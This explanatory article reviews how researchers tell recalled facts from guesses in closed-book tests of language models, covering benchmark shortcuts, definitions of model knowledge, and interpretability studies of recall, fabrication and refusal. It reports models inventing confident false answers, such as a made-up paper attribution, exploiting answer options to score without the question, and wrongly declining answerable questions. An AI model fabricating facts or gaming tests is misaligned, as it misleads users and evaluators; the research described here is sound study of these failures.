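# Recall or guesswork: what a language model's answer shows when it is given no context

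## What is a model tested on when it gets neither a passage nor answer options?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody can read a list of facts directly from these numbers, so researchers ask the model questions to find out which facts it has picked up. In a closed-book question, the model gets no passage to read, no search engine and no answer options. It can draw only on the wording of the question and on what training left in its parameters, known as parametric knowledge.

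Different processes can produce the same reply. A model that names a scientist's birthplace may be reproducing a fact from its training text, inferring a likely country from the surname, or filling the slot with a town that sounds right. The same procedure generates the answer in each case. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Picking at random in proportion to the probabilities is called sampling. Before the pick, a setting called temperature, t, sharpens or flattens the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/t and rescaling them to sum to one. Suppose a model gives three candidate birthplaces 60%, 30% and 10%. At t = 0.5 these become about 78%, 20% and 2%; at t = 2, about 47%, 33% and 19%. At t =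 0 the software always takes the top candidate, so the reader sees one birthplace and not the 40% probability the model gave to the other two. The procedure doesn't stop when the model lacks a fact, because some token is always the most probable.

Most of a model's facts come from pretraining, in which developers run it over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters to make each actual next token more probable. A sentence about one scientist's birthplace strengthens the link between that person and that town. It also slightly strengthens a general link between names of that kind and places of that kind, which makes educated guesses possible. After that, in post-training, developers train the model on example conversations and with rewards for good answers, which shapes how readily it answers or declines.

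### One question asked in four ways

*STARC* (Berzak, Malmaud and Levy, 2020) introduces OneStopQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions on Guardian articles that is designed to resist guessing. One of its questions is about the purpose of the 1961 Convention on Drugs. The passage is mainly about Bolivia, whose government wanted its indigenous people to be free to chew coca leaves. It mentions in passing that the convention governs international drugs policy. The four options are regulating international drugs policy, discussing coca chewing in Bolivia, discussing the legal status of Bolivia's constitution, and negotiating extradition agreements for traffickers.

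Given both the passage and the options, a model can find the relevant phrase and match it to the first option without any prior knowledge of the treaty. Given only the options, it has to compare the four with each other and with whatever knowledge it has stored. General sense helps here, because two of the options concern only Bolivia, which is an unlikely purpose for a worldwide treaty. Ruling those out leaves a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Given only the passage, the model has no options to eliminate, but it can still find the answer in the text and put it into words.

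Without a passage or answer options, the model has to supply the answer itself. This question is still easy, because the words "Convention on Drugs" come close to answering it. A model with no training data about the treaty could answer that it was meant to control drugs internationally, and a grader would mark that correct. Asking in which city delegates signed it would better test whether the model has stored facts about the treaty, although the answer, New York, is among the first cities anyone would guess for a United Nations treaty.

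The label "closed-book" does not always mean that the model sees only the question. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) uses it for tests in which the model sees the question and the answer choices, and treats the result as a measure of parametric knowledge. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) uses it for tests that give the model the question alone. Scores from the two set-ups are not comparable, and the difference can be large.

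### How much survives when researchers remove the input

Researchers started comparing these conditions because they doubted that reading tests measured reading. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained the models of the time on popular tests after scrambling either the passages or the questions. In one of these, the Children's Book Test, a model chooses the word missing from a sentence out of ten candidates. One model restored 50.6% of missing names with the story scrambled, compared with 74.9% with the story intact. Another model restored slightly more missing verbs without the story (55.7%) than with it (52.5%).

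SQuAD, a test on encyclopedia paragraphs, has no list of candidate answers. Without a usable passage, the score fell from 70.7% exact matches to 0.6%. The 2018 model could answer only by marking words in the text it was given, and that text was now random words with the answers to various questions scattered through it. Because the model could not write an answer of its own, the 0.6% is not the guess floor for open questions, meaning the share a model would get right without having stored the facts.

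Multiple-choice reading tests leave the model with much more information. Berzak and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, separately on each reduced input. Two years later, Liusie, Raina and Gales trained another small model, ELECTRA, without the passages (*World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, 2022). Every test in the table has four options, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

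| Test | Study | Full input | No passage | Options alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Berzak and colleagues | 82.9% | 47.1% | 40.0% |
| OneStopQA | Berzak and colleagues | 86.0% | 37.2% | 34.7% |
| RACE++ | Liusie and colleagues | 85.0% | 57.3% | – |
| COSMOSQA | Liusie and colleagues | 84.5% | 68.5% | – |
| ReClor | Liusie and colleagues | 69.8% | 51.8% | – |

On RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese schools, the model scored 22 points above chance without the passage and 15 points above chance when it saw only the options. Most of its advantage therefore came from how people write right and wrong answers. Human volunteers without the passage scored about 39% on RACE and 32% on OneStopQA. They and RoBERTa mostly got different questions right, and both were correct on only 18% of RACE items and 12% of OneStopQA items. The researchers suspect that the model had picked up statistical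 regularities that people find hard to spot.

Liusie and colleagues put more weight on ordinary world knowledge. One RACE++ question asks for the name of Mina's sister and offers Sue, Emma, Jenny and David; anyone can rule out David without the passage. To measure how far such knowledge narrows the choice, they compute the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options, H = −Σ p log₂ p, and convert it to an "effective number of options", 2 to the power H. Four equally likely options give 4, ruling out David and leaving the other three equally likely gives 3, and certainty gives 1. When three graduate students tried the questions without passages, they got 92% right on the hundred where this number was lowest and 32% on the hundred where it was highest. People could therefore mostly use the same shortcut as the model. After training on RACE++ without passages, the model also scored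 54% on COSMOSQA without passages, which is hard to explain by quirks of a single dataset.

Modern language models need no special training to answer questions from the options alone. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), models that saw only the options scored higher in 11 of 12 cases than they would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. *No Question, No Passage, No Problem* reports the same for five reading benchmarks with the passage and question removed. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) found that all but one of its reasoning models scored above 80% on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical sense, when given only the options.

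Such scores need not come from cheap tricks. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models only the options from three benchmarks. All scored well above random; GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a grade-school science test. The researchers then read the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering ARC items. Some of it was shallow, such as picking the "messiest" number. Often, though, a model first worked out what the missing question must have been. Where it did so and chose correctly, its reconstruction matched the real question 83% of the time; where it chose wrongly, 9%. Answering a reconstructed question can take real knowledge of science, so even the options-only condition is not a clean measure of guessing. (The written reasoning is only soft evidence of what the model did, as the researchers concede,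 and they could not exclude that the models had met some items in training.)

Answer options don't always give away the correct answer. In *EpiQAL* (2026), a benchmark of epidemiology questions, four models that saw only the options did no better than random guessing. This result doesn't show how many options a model could rule out if it also saw the question.

The score a model keeps when its input is reduced reveals little about where that score comes from. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, measured the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps, R = (s − c)/(f − c), where s is the score on the reduced input, f the score on the full input and c the chance level. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, models that saw only the second sentence kept 26–51%. On BioASQ, a set of yes/no questions from biomedicine,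 models without the evidence passages kept 64–89%. The MNLI score probably comes from wording, since annotators tended to put words like "not" and "never" in sentences that contradict the first. The BioASQ score most likely comes from biomedical knowledge, because a simple classifier trained on the questions' wording did no better than always giving the more common answer on the three most recent test sets. Telling the two cases apart required that classifier as well as the scores. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, treats the no-evidence score as a mixture of answer priors and parametric knowledge.

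### Why guessing survives without options

When options give away the answer, one remedy is to remove them. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, on the ground that choosing an answer and producing one are different tasks. They trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where random guessing would score 10%. The extra wrong answers had not lowered the model's score, perhaps because a language model had written them. When the researchers removed the options from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores fell by over 20%.

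Guessing does not account for all of that fall. A model, like a person, may recognise an answer that it cannot produce unaided. Many questions also make no sense without their options, and the researchers had to discard more than half of the items in the benchmarks they converted.

Without answer options, a model can still guess correctly, but usually less often. With k options and no other information, a guess has a 1/k chance of being right. Without options, the expected accuracy from guessing is the average chance that the best guess from the available cues is right. That depends on how many answers are plausible and how evenly the correct answers are spread among them. A question about someone's exact date of birth has thousands of plausible answers. A question about their country of birth has perhaps a dozen once the name has ruled out the others, and a yes/no question has two even when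 they aren't listed.

The figures in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) follow this pattern. Four OLMo models, tested without passages, correctly answered 2.4–5.8% of the questions in the first version of SQuAD and 36–61% of those in BoolQ, a yes/no set. They scored 52–56% on the second version of SQuAD, which includes questions that the passages do not answer. These higher scores are unlikely to reflect greater knowledge of the topics, because the prompt allowed the reply "unanswerable" and a model could earn marks by giving it.

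*Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) tests models pretrained on text in which software had replaced the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders, so the models could not store most of the facts. Tested closed-book, they recalled almost no facts, and their accuracy stayed close to random at every model size. The floor, meaning the score from guessing alone, therefore looks low on such questions, though not necessarily zero. This estimate may be too low for ordinary models, because the software also masked the names in the test questions and so removed surname cues that could help with guessing. However, the software missed 10–13% of the names in the pretraining text, so the models may have learned a few facts, which would raise the estimate.

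Many studies nevertheless assume that guessing would score zero. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, argue that because a closed-book model has no outside source, "any correctly answered question reflects knowledge stored within the model's parameters". The model does lack an outside source, but that shows only that the answer came from the parameters and the question together. The parameters also hold patterns such as naming conventions, how often places occur and what treaties are usually about, and any of these can produce a correct answer about a fact the model never stored. *FutureBench* (2026) still counts an item as "known" when a model answers it correctly without context, though it does record wrong answers and abstentions separately.

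*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models with search tools off on benchmarks meant for search agents. The models still solved between 20.4% and 62.0% of the questions, but the paper warns that such success "does not prove memorization". A question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right, which helps a model that is guessing among a few likely answers.

### Six cases behind three kinds of answer

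A grader sees a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention. In each case, the model may or may not have stored the fact. The table uses the question about where delegates signed the 1961 convention as its example.

| Response | Fact stored | Fact not stored |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Recall: "New York", from a record of the signing | Lucky or heuristic guess: "New York", because the United Nations has its seat there |
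| Wrong | Recall failure: "Vienna", although another wording brings out "New York" | Fabrication: "Vienna", stated as fact |
| Abstention | "I don't know", although another prompt brings out "New York" | "I don't know", and no prompt brings out "New York" |

An accuracy score separates right answers from wrong ones but doesn't show whether the model recalled or guessed them. The classical correction for guessing estimates how many of the right answers were recalled and how many were guessed, but it doesn't identify which ones.

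*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) separates two kinds of guess from exact recall in a model's completions of factual sentences. If the model has no confidence in its completion, the paper classes it as random guesswork. A confident completion is a heuristic answer if a cue such as a name would explain the choice, and exact recall if no such cue would. Heuristic guesses are hard to tell from recall because they can be confident, stable and often correct. In a broader sense, a guess is any answer that does not come from a stored record of the fact asked for. This includes sound deductions, such as working out a person's age in 1961 from a stored birth year.

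The abstention row can mislead as well. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added an "Unknown" choice to true/false and multiple-choice questions and found cases where "the model can answer, yet says it cannot". Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" barely changed how often models chose that option, so in those cases they were responding to the presence of an extra option rather than its meaning. Many of the questions tested logical reasoning, so the paper shows that models can abstain when they are able to answer (the left-hand abstention cell), but not how often they do so on factual questions.

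### When a model counts as knowing a fact

Researchers often call everything in the left-hand column knowledge, but they disagree on the criteria for it. The most lenient criterion is one correct answer. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) trace it to LAMA, a fill-in-the-blank test of facts. By this criterion, a model knows the capital of Germany if it completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". They object that the same model may answer "Hamburg" when the sentence is worded differently.

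A second approach is to vary the wording of the prompt. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) sets a probability threshold above one half and sorts facts into three groups, according to whether the right answer's probability exceeds the threshold under every wording, only some wordings, or none. The first two groups lie inside the model's knowledge boundary. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, makes the same distinction and describes the middle group as stored in the model's parameters but sensitive to the form of the prompt.

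Each version of the wording test has weaknesses. Accepting a single success gives luck more chances. If graders count hits and ignore probabilities, a guesser with a 10% chance on each of ten independent wordings will succeed at least once 65% of the time. Requiring success under every wording stops that guesser, but it also excludes facts that the model has stored but cannot always retrieve. Nor does it stop the heuristic guesser, because the surname in the question is the same in every wording.

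Philosophers have stricter standards. Fierro and colleagues translate five of their definitions into conditions on a model:

- A true belief that coheres with everything else the model believes. On this view a lucky guess fails because a guess is not a belief.
- A justified true belief. A guess fails because nothing justifies it.
- A true belief that the model reaches by aiming at the truth, which rules out success by accident.
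- A belief that leads to correct predictions about related matters, at least most of the time.
- Membership in a "knowledge bank". In its extreme form this makes anything the model outputs knowledge, and the researchers advise against using it.

The choice of definition can change whether a model counts as knowing a fact. The researchers asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore does not know the fact under the coherence definition. It does under the justification definition, because it gave correct reasons when told to explain step by step. It also meets the predictive definition, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right.

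Specialists do not agree on a standard either. In a survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, the truth-aiming definition had the most support, from 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists. When asked whether language models currently know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes.

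Whether a model has stored a fact is a narrower question, which experiments can test without settling that dispute. A model has stored a fact if it can reproduce it under at least some conditions without working it out from other facts. It doesn't need to be coherent or have reasons for its answer, so Llama-3 may well have stored the fact that platypuses are mammals while contradicting itself about eggs. But one correct reply isn't enough to show that a fact is stored. Fierro and colleagues reach a similar position starting from philosophy. Their protocols for the two most popular definitions of knowledge include tracing an answer to training text that states the fact, and looking inside the model for signs that it recalled the fact rather than guessed.

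## What happens inside a model when it recalls a fact, makes one up or declines to answer?

A language model that reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" will probably continue with "Seattle", and researchers can follow how that word comes about inside the network. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its hidden state. The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019 on which much of the early work relied. Each layer adds two updates to every token's hidden state h:

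h_new = h_old + a + m

The update a comes from attention, a set of parallel units called heads that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The update m comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token's hidden state separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token, here "downtown", into probabilities for the next token. Only attention moves information between tokens, so whatever the model has stored about the Space Needle must reach "downtown" through attention.

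### From a name to a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for the hidden states that matter most with a method they call causal tracing. It takes three runs of the model:

1. The model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. They add random noise to the starting numbers for "Space Needle". The model loses track of what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
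3. They repeat the noisy run but put back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer.

If "Seattle" returns on the third run, the restored state carried information the answer depends on. Repeating that run for every token and layer shows where the model carries this information.

Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, won back 8.7 points. The MLP updates at that token accounted for up to 6.6 points and the attention updates for only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers work like a lookup table, which takes in a name and returns stored properties. They then showed that they could write to the table: by changing the weights of one MLP they could make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, and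 on a standard editing test the method installed 99.8% of the new answers. (A successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact. It doesn't prove that the model kept the original fact there.)

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied how a fact gets from the name to the end of the sentence. The researchers blocked attention from the last token to chosen earlier tokens, a few layers at a time, in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Blocking the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35–45%.

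To see what the name's hidden state contained, the researchers fed it to the model's output stage as if it were the final hidden state and listed the 50 most probable tokens. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "NFL", "football" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, nearly half the tokens on a typical list also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. When the researchers instead used the average of the numbers that represented the name's tokens before the first layer, the share was 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J.

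Recall therefore seems to take three steps. MLPs add attributes of the subject to the hidden state at the end of its name. The last token of the prompt picks up information from the other words, such as "is in downtown", about what sort of attribute the sentence needs. Attention heads in the upper layers then copy a matching attribute to that last token. Geva and colleagues observed this last step in about 70% of predictions. They place most of the first step in early layers, whereas Meng and colleagues stress the middle ones. In both accounts, the model adds far more attributes than it needs. When the name comes first in the sentence, its hidden state can't depend on the words after it, so the model adds attributes there without information about which one the sentence needs.

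### Correct answers that did not come from recall

Both studies looked only at prompts that the model had completed correctly, and treated the answers as recalled. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* checked that assumption on the 1,209 facts behind the conclusions about GPT-2 XL. For 510 of them, it found a cue that could have produced the answer without a stored fact. The cue was the wording of the sentence in 335 cases, a person's name in 155, and both in 20. The wording "professionally plays the sport of ice", for instance, will get "hockey" whoever the person is.

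The researchers also checked how popular each fact's subject was. Of the 1,209 facts, 365 had subjects that scored below 1,000 on a measure of Wikipedia page views, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them. Of these, 172 were also among the 510 facts with a detected cue. Only 478 facts, about 40%, had both a popular subject and no detected cue. The model may have stored some of the 510 facts even though it could also have guessed them, so that figure can't be read as a count of guesses. The 478 can't be read as a count of recalled facts, because each fact came with only one wording and the researchers could not test whether the answer would survive a rewording.

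They built new datasets, called PRISM, to study each process separately. Three tests sort a model's completions into four scenarios:

- **Is it a fact of the right type?** A birthplace prompt needs a place. Ordinary sentences from Wikipedia, whose next word is not a name or number, serve as a comparison in which the model is just continuing text.
- **Is the answer stable?** If it appears among the model's top three predictions for at least five rewordings, it counts as confident. If it appears for only one, it counts as guesswork.
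- **Could a cue explain it?** One filter looks for words shared by the subject and the answer. Another asks the model where the person's name is common. A third replaces the subject with "he", "she" or "it" to see whether the wording alone brings out the answer.

The examples of heuristics use invented names, so the model cannot have memorised anything about them. An answer counts as exact recall only if it is correct, confident and free of detected cues, and its subject is popular. The table gives an example of each scenario from GPT-2 XL, with what the researchers found when they traced it and blocked attention.

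| Scenario | Example | Most important site in causal tracing | Fall in probability with the name blocked | Fall with other words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | "Benjamin later joined a number of" → "other" | Late layers, last token | 7% | 50% |
| Guesswork | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (correct: Berlin) | Late layers, last token | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristic | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → "Japan" | No single site | Little or none | 20% |
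| Exact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" | Middle-layer MLPs, end of the name | 80% | 15–45% |

Only exact recall shows the clear peak at the end of the name that Meng and colleagues reported. In guesswork, the attention and MLP updates seem to bring up the answer only as a candidate ranked below the top three, and the researchers think that late MLPs at the last token then raise its probability. The heuristic row is harder to interpret because it averages opposite effects. Blocking the name raised the probability of answers that came from the wording and slightly lowered that of answers that came from the name. One would expect a larger fall in the second case, since only the name points to "Japan", but the study does not explain why the fall was small.

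When the researchers mixed the three factual scenarios in equal parts, the average map again showed the recall peak, although two-thirds of the examples were not recall. An average over many correct answers can therefore show this peak even if the model did not recall most of them.

The researchers trained a small network to identify which of four scenarios an answer belonged to, using causal-tracing results at three tokens. It was right 72% of the time for GPT-2 XL, and 78% and 74% of the time for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, compared with 25% by chance. Ordinary text was the easiest scenario to identify. On the three factual scenarios alone, accuracy for GPT-2 XL was 67%, calculated from the published counts, and the network misclassified 52 of 250 recalled facts as heuristics. Every recall example has a popular subject and every heuristic example has an invented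 one, so the network may partly have learned to detect familiar names rather than differences in how the model produced its answer.

The filters also miss some cues. GPT-2 XL made 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects in which the filters found no cue. In some of these, the model linked "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. The popularity requirement catches such cases when the subject is unknown, but an undetected cue can still explain a correct answer about a famous subject. The traces also changed with the probability of the answer, even within a scenario. All the prompts are simple sentences that begin with the subject, and together they cover seven relations, such as birthplace and citizenship.

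### How a model registers that a name is unfamiliar

None of these completions was a refusal. The models in PRISM only continue text, and "I don't know" is rarely the most likely continuation of "Sonar Kollektiv originated in". Chat models sometimes decline, partly because of a signal that forms at the end of the name, where recall also begins.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found the signal with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary of directions. Each entry, or feature, is active on only some inputs. The researchers tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B, on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. This division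 is rough because lucky guesses can put an entity in the wrong group.

Some features in the middle layers separated the two groups across all four types of entity. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to LeBron James and the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine", and another to the made-up player Wilson Brown and "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers added their directions to the hidden states of the chat models, a technique called steering. With the unknown-entity direction added, Gemma 2 2B declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The added vectors were large, about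 twice the size of the hidden state itself, and the effects were weaker in the 9B and 8B models.

The same features influence recall. The attention heads that extract attributes attend more to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues turned up the unknown-entity feature, those heads attended less to the name, even when it was a known one. An unfamiliar name may therefore make a refusal more likely and make it harder for any stored fact to reach the end of the prompt.

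### How a familiar name can lead to a fabrication

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced a similar mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him. This response depended on a group of "can't answer" features. The user-assistant conversation format was enough to activate them, so the model declined by default. A question about Michael Jordan activated other features, for familiar names and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "basketball". When the researchers strengthened the familiar-name features while the model processed the Batkin question, it named a seemingly random sport.

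In the reverse experiment, turning up the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, so this pathway is probably only part of the mechanism.

Familiarity with the name removes the default refusal, whether or not the model has stored the fact. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. Several of the familiar-name features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan, and suppressing them enough made the model decline. When asked about a less well-known researcher, it declined without any intervention.

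The recall pathway suggests why such a fabrication sounds right. A familiar name activates related attributes, which for Karpathy presumably include deep learning. If the model has stored no title under his name, a famous title from his field is a likely continuation. A model might also make the opposite error and decline to give the one fact it has stored about an obscure person, because the name does not suppress the refusal.

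### Why a warning signal may not stop an answer

Other factors besides familiar names lead models to answer when they should decline. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of unanswerable questions. KUQ, the only closed-book set, has open questions with no definite answer. The other two supply passages that lack the necessary information.

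They measured whether each model leaned towards answering or refusing before it wrote anything. Their measure, the margin Δ, is the score of the highest-scoring first token for an answer minus that of the highest-scoring first token for a refusal. Its sign matched whether the model then answered or refused in 97.6% of cases. The margin was usually lower when a question had no answer. A random answerable question had a higher margin than a random unanswerable one 81% of the time (an AUROC of 0.81). But the margin was still positive, in favour of answering, on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

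Because every attention head and MLP adds its own update, Δ is a sum of their contributions. To find which ones matter, the researchers attached an adjustable valve to each head and MLP and trained the valves to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They ran this training twice, once with pressure to open every valve and once with pressure to close every valve. They called parts commitment-promoting if their valves stayed open under pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if their valves stayed closed under pressure to open. Together, the two groups made up a median of 5.2% of a model's heads and MLPs. The commitment-promoting parts tended to sit in earlier layers, so the push to answer built up before most of the correction arrived.

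Two kinds of intervention tested this account:

| Intervention | Wrongly declined (answerable questions) | Wrongly answered (unanswerable questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Commitment-promoting parts amplified up to 3 times | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention-promoting parts amplified up to 3 times | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Moderately amplifying either group of parts reduces one type of error but increases the other, much as changing the model's general willingness to answer would. At extreme strengths, amplifying the commitment-promoting parts tenfold nearly eliminated wrongful refusals, but amplifying the abstention-promoting parts even a thousandfold left many wrongful answers.

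The second intervention removed parts of the models. As expected, removing the abstention-promoting parts flipped more decisions from declining to answering (17.1%) than the other way (7.8%). Removing the commitment-promoting parts also flipped more decisions towards answering (31.7%) than towards declining (3.4%), although it should have made the models decline more often. The AUROC fell by 0.17, compared with 0.07 when the researchers removed random parts. This happened because the valve test selects parts that push towards an answer more when the question is answerable. These parts therefore also help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, which the name "commitment-promoting" leaves out.

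Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small network on the contributions of these parts. It chose correctly between answering and declining 12.2 percentage points more often than a rule based on the sign of Δ, and wrongful refusals fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Adding the contributions into a single score evidently loses useful information. However, the study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, so it provides little direct evidence about a model that invents someone's birthplace.

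### What a forced refusal does to the fact

Kazei (2026) studies fabricated facts in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. Of 784 factual questions, the main model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered 30.0% correctly and 51.3% incorrectly, and declined 18.8%. Kazei found a direction in the hidden state that separates upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers, then pushed the state along it once, just before the first word of the answer.

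A push slightly smaller than the hidden state itself made 97% of 30 previously wrong answers begin like a refusal, typically with "As". But only 30% ended as refusals, because the model often wrote "As of 2024" and went on to state a fact. Forcing the opening words without changing the hidden state gave about the same result. So it seems that the direction controls how the reply starts and ordinary text prediction produces the rest.

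Pushing the model away from refusal turned 77% of previous refusals into wrong answers and hardly any into correct ones. This model, at least, had mostly refused questions it could not have answered correctly. Of the answers that were already correct, 93% stayed correct under this push, and about half stayed correct under even the strongest push towards refusal. A model can evidently begin to refuse and still state a fact it has stored.

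In Gemma 2 2B, a very strong push turned 87% of wrong answers into refusals. Pushes smaller than the hidden state turned 30–40% into refusals, compared with 3–20% for pushes of the same size in random directions. Llama 3.2 3B gave too few wrong answers on the test questions for a clear result.

Kazei disagrees with the Anthropic account about whether a model answers or refuses by default. Qwen3-1.7B appears to answer by default. All 147 refusals came on questions about events after the model's training cutoff. Nearly all of those questions mention a year, so the date may have triggered the refusals. A search through 32,768 features found one that produces the opening of a refusal but none that marks a fabrication. This suggests that the model fabricates when it tries to answer as usual but lacks the fact. The search covered only one dictionary at one layer, though, and could have missed a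 signal spread over many features.

Nobody had systematically checked the answer key before the experiments, and a later automated audit flagged errors in it. These errors could change whether an answer was marked right or wrong, but not whether a reply counted as an answer or a refusal.

### Do larger models work the same way?

The recall pathway has the best support across sizes. The PRISM tests gave essentially the same traces in GPT-2 XL and in Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Features for familiar names also appear in several model families, including the commercial Claude 3.5 Haiku, but steering had weaker effects in the 8B and 9B models, which is a reason not to assume that effect sizes hold in larger models. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the search for the commit-abstain circuit in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B. The network trained on the circuit again chose better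 than Δ alone, by 6.3 points on average on new question sets. Their amplification and removal results come from the ten smaller models.

Whether a model guesses or declines by default may depend more on its training than on its size, so a large model could do either. On questions about events after the cutoff, Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of those it did not get right, while Qwen3-1.7B declined only about a third, although their overall accuracy was nearly the same. Kazei attributes the difference to post-training, noting that Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions it had answered confidently and wrongly, while the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step.

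It is even less clear that these experiments apply to models that generate thinking before they answer. Kazei switched thinking off in Qwen3, and Δ describes the choice at the first token. A model that thinks first can bring up related facts, propose an answer and drop it before the user sees a word, so its state at the end of the prompt may not determine whether it will answer.

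## How many correct answers could be guesses?

Blind guessing rarely succeeds on a question without answer options, but a model seldom has to guess blindly. Some answers are common. In LAMA, a fill-in-the-blank test of facts, the answer is French for 60% of the questions about native languages and Antarctica for 72% of those about continents (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021, *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*). A first name is often a clue to gender, and a surname to nationality. The question may also contain the answer, as in "Who makes the Apple Watch?" And a model may have learned part of the answer. If it has learned only the century in which someone was born, it has about a 1 in 100 chance of guessing the right year, or 1 in 10 if it has learned the decade.

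Zhong and colleagues measured how many of LAMA's questions can be answered from such clues without a language model. Always giving the most frequent answer for each relation, meaning a type of fact such as place of birth or manufacturer, scored 22.0%. BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks, scored 31.1% with the test's original prompts. The researchers also trained a simple word-counting classifier on facts that were not in the test. From these it could learn that a product with "Chevrolet" in its name probably comes from Chevrolet. It scored 24.6% on LAMA overall and 62.0% on manufacturers.

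Two more models, versions of BERT with all or part of their pretraining erased, were trained on the same separate facts. At least one of the three models could predict 10,546 of LAMA's 34,039 facts, or 31%. The real BERT got 41.5% of these predictable facts right and 24.3% of the rest. BERT may well have stored many of the predictable facts, but a correct answer about one of them is weak evidence that it stored that fact.

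### Early tests that took the clues away

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) compares BERT to a quiz contestant who says that the actor Jean Marais spoke French, and then that Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, spoke Italian. The second answer suggests that the contestant may have guessed the first from the name. BERT gave both answers. It also answered Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, two other French-speaking actors.

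To find out how much names helped, the researchers deleted questions from LAMA in two steps. First they removed those whose answer appears in the subject's name. These made up 12% of the test and 81% of the questions about manufacturers, and without them BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3%. Then they asked BERT in which language, city or country each part of a person's name is common, and deleted the question if the right answer was among its top three. This removed more than half of the questions on nationality and native language, and the score fell to 20.2%.

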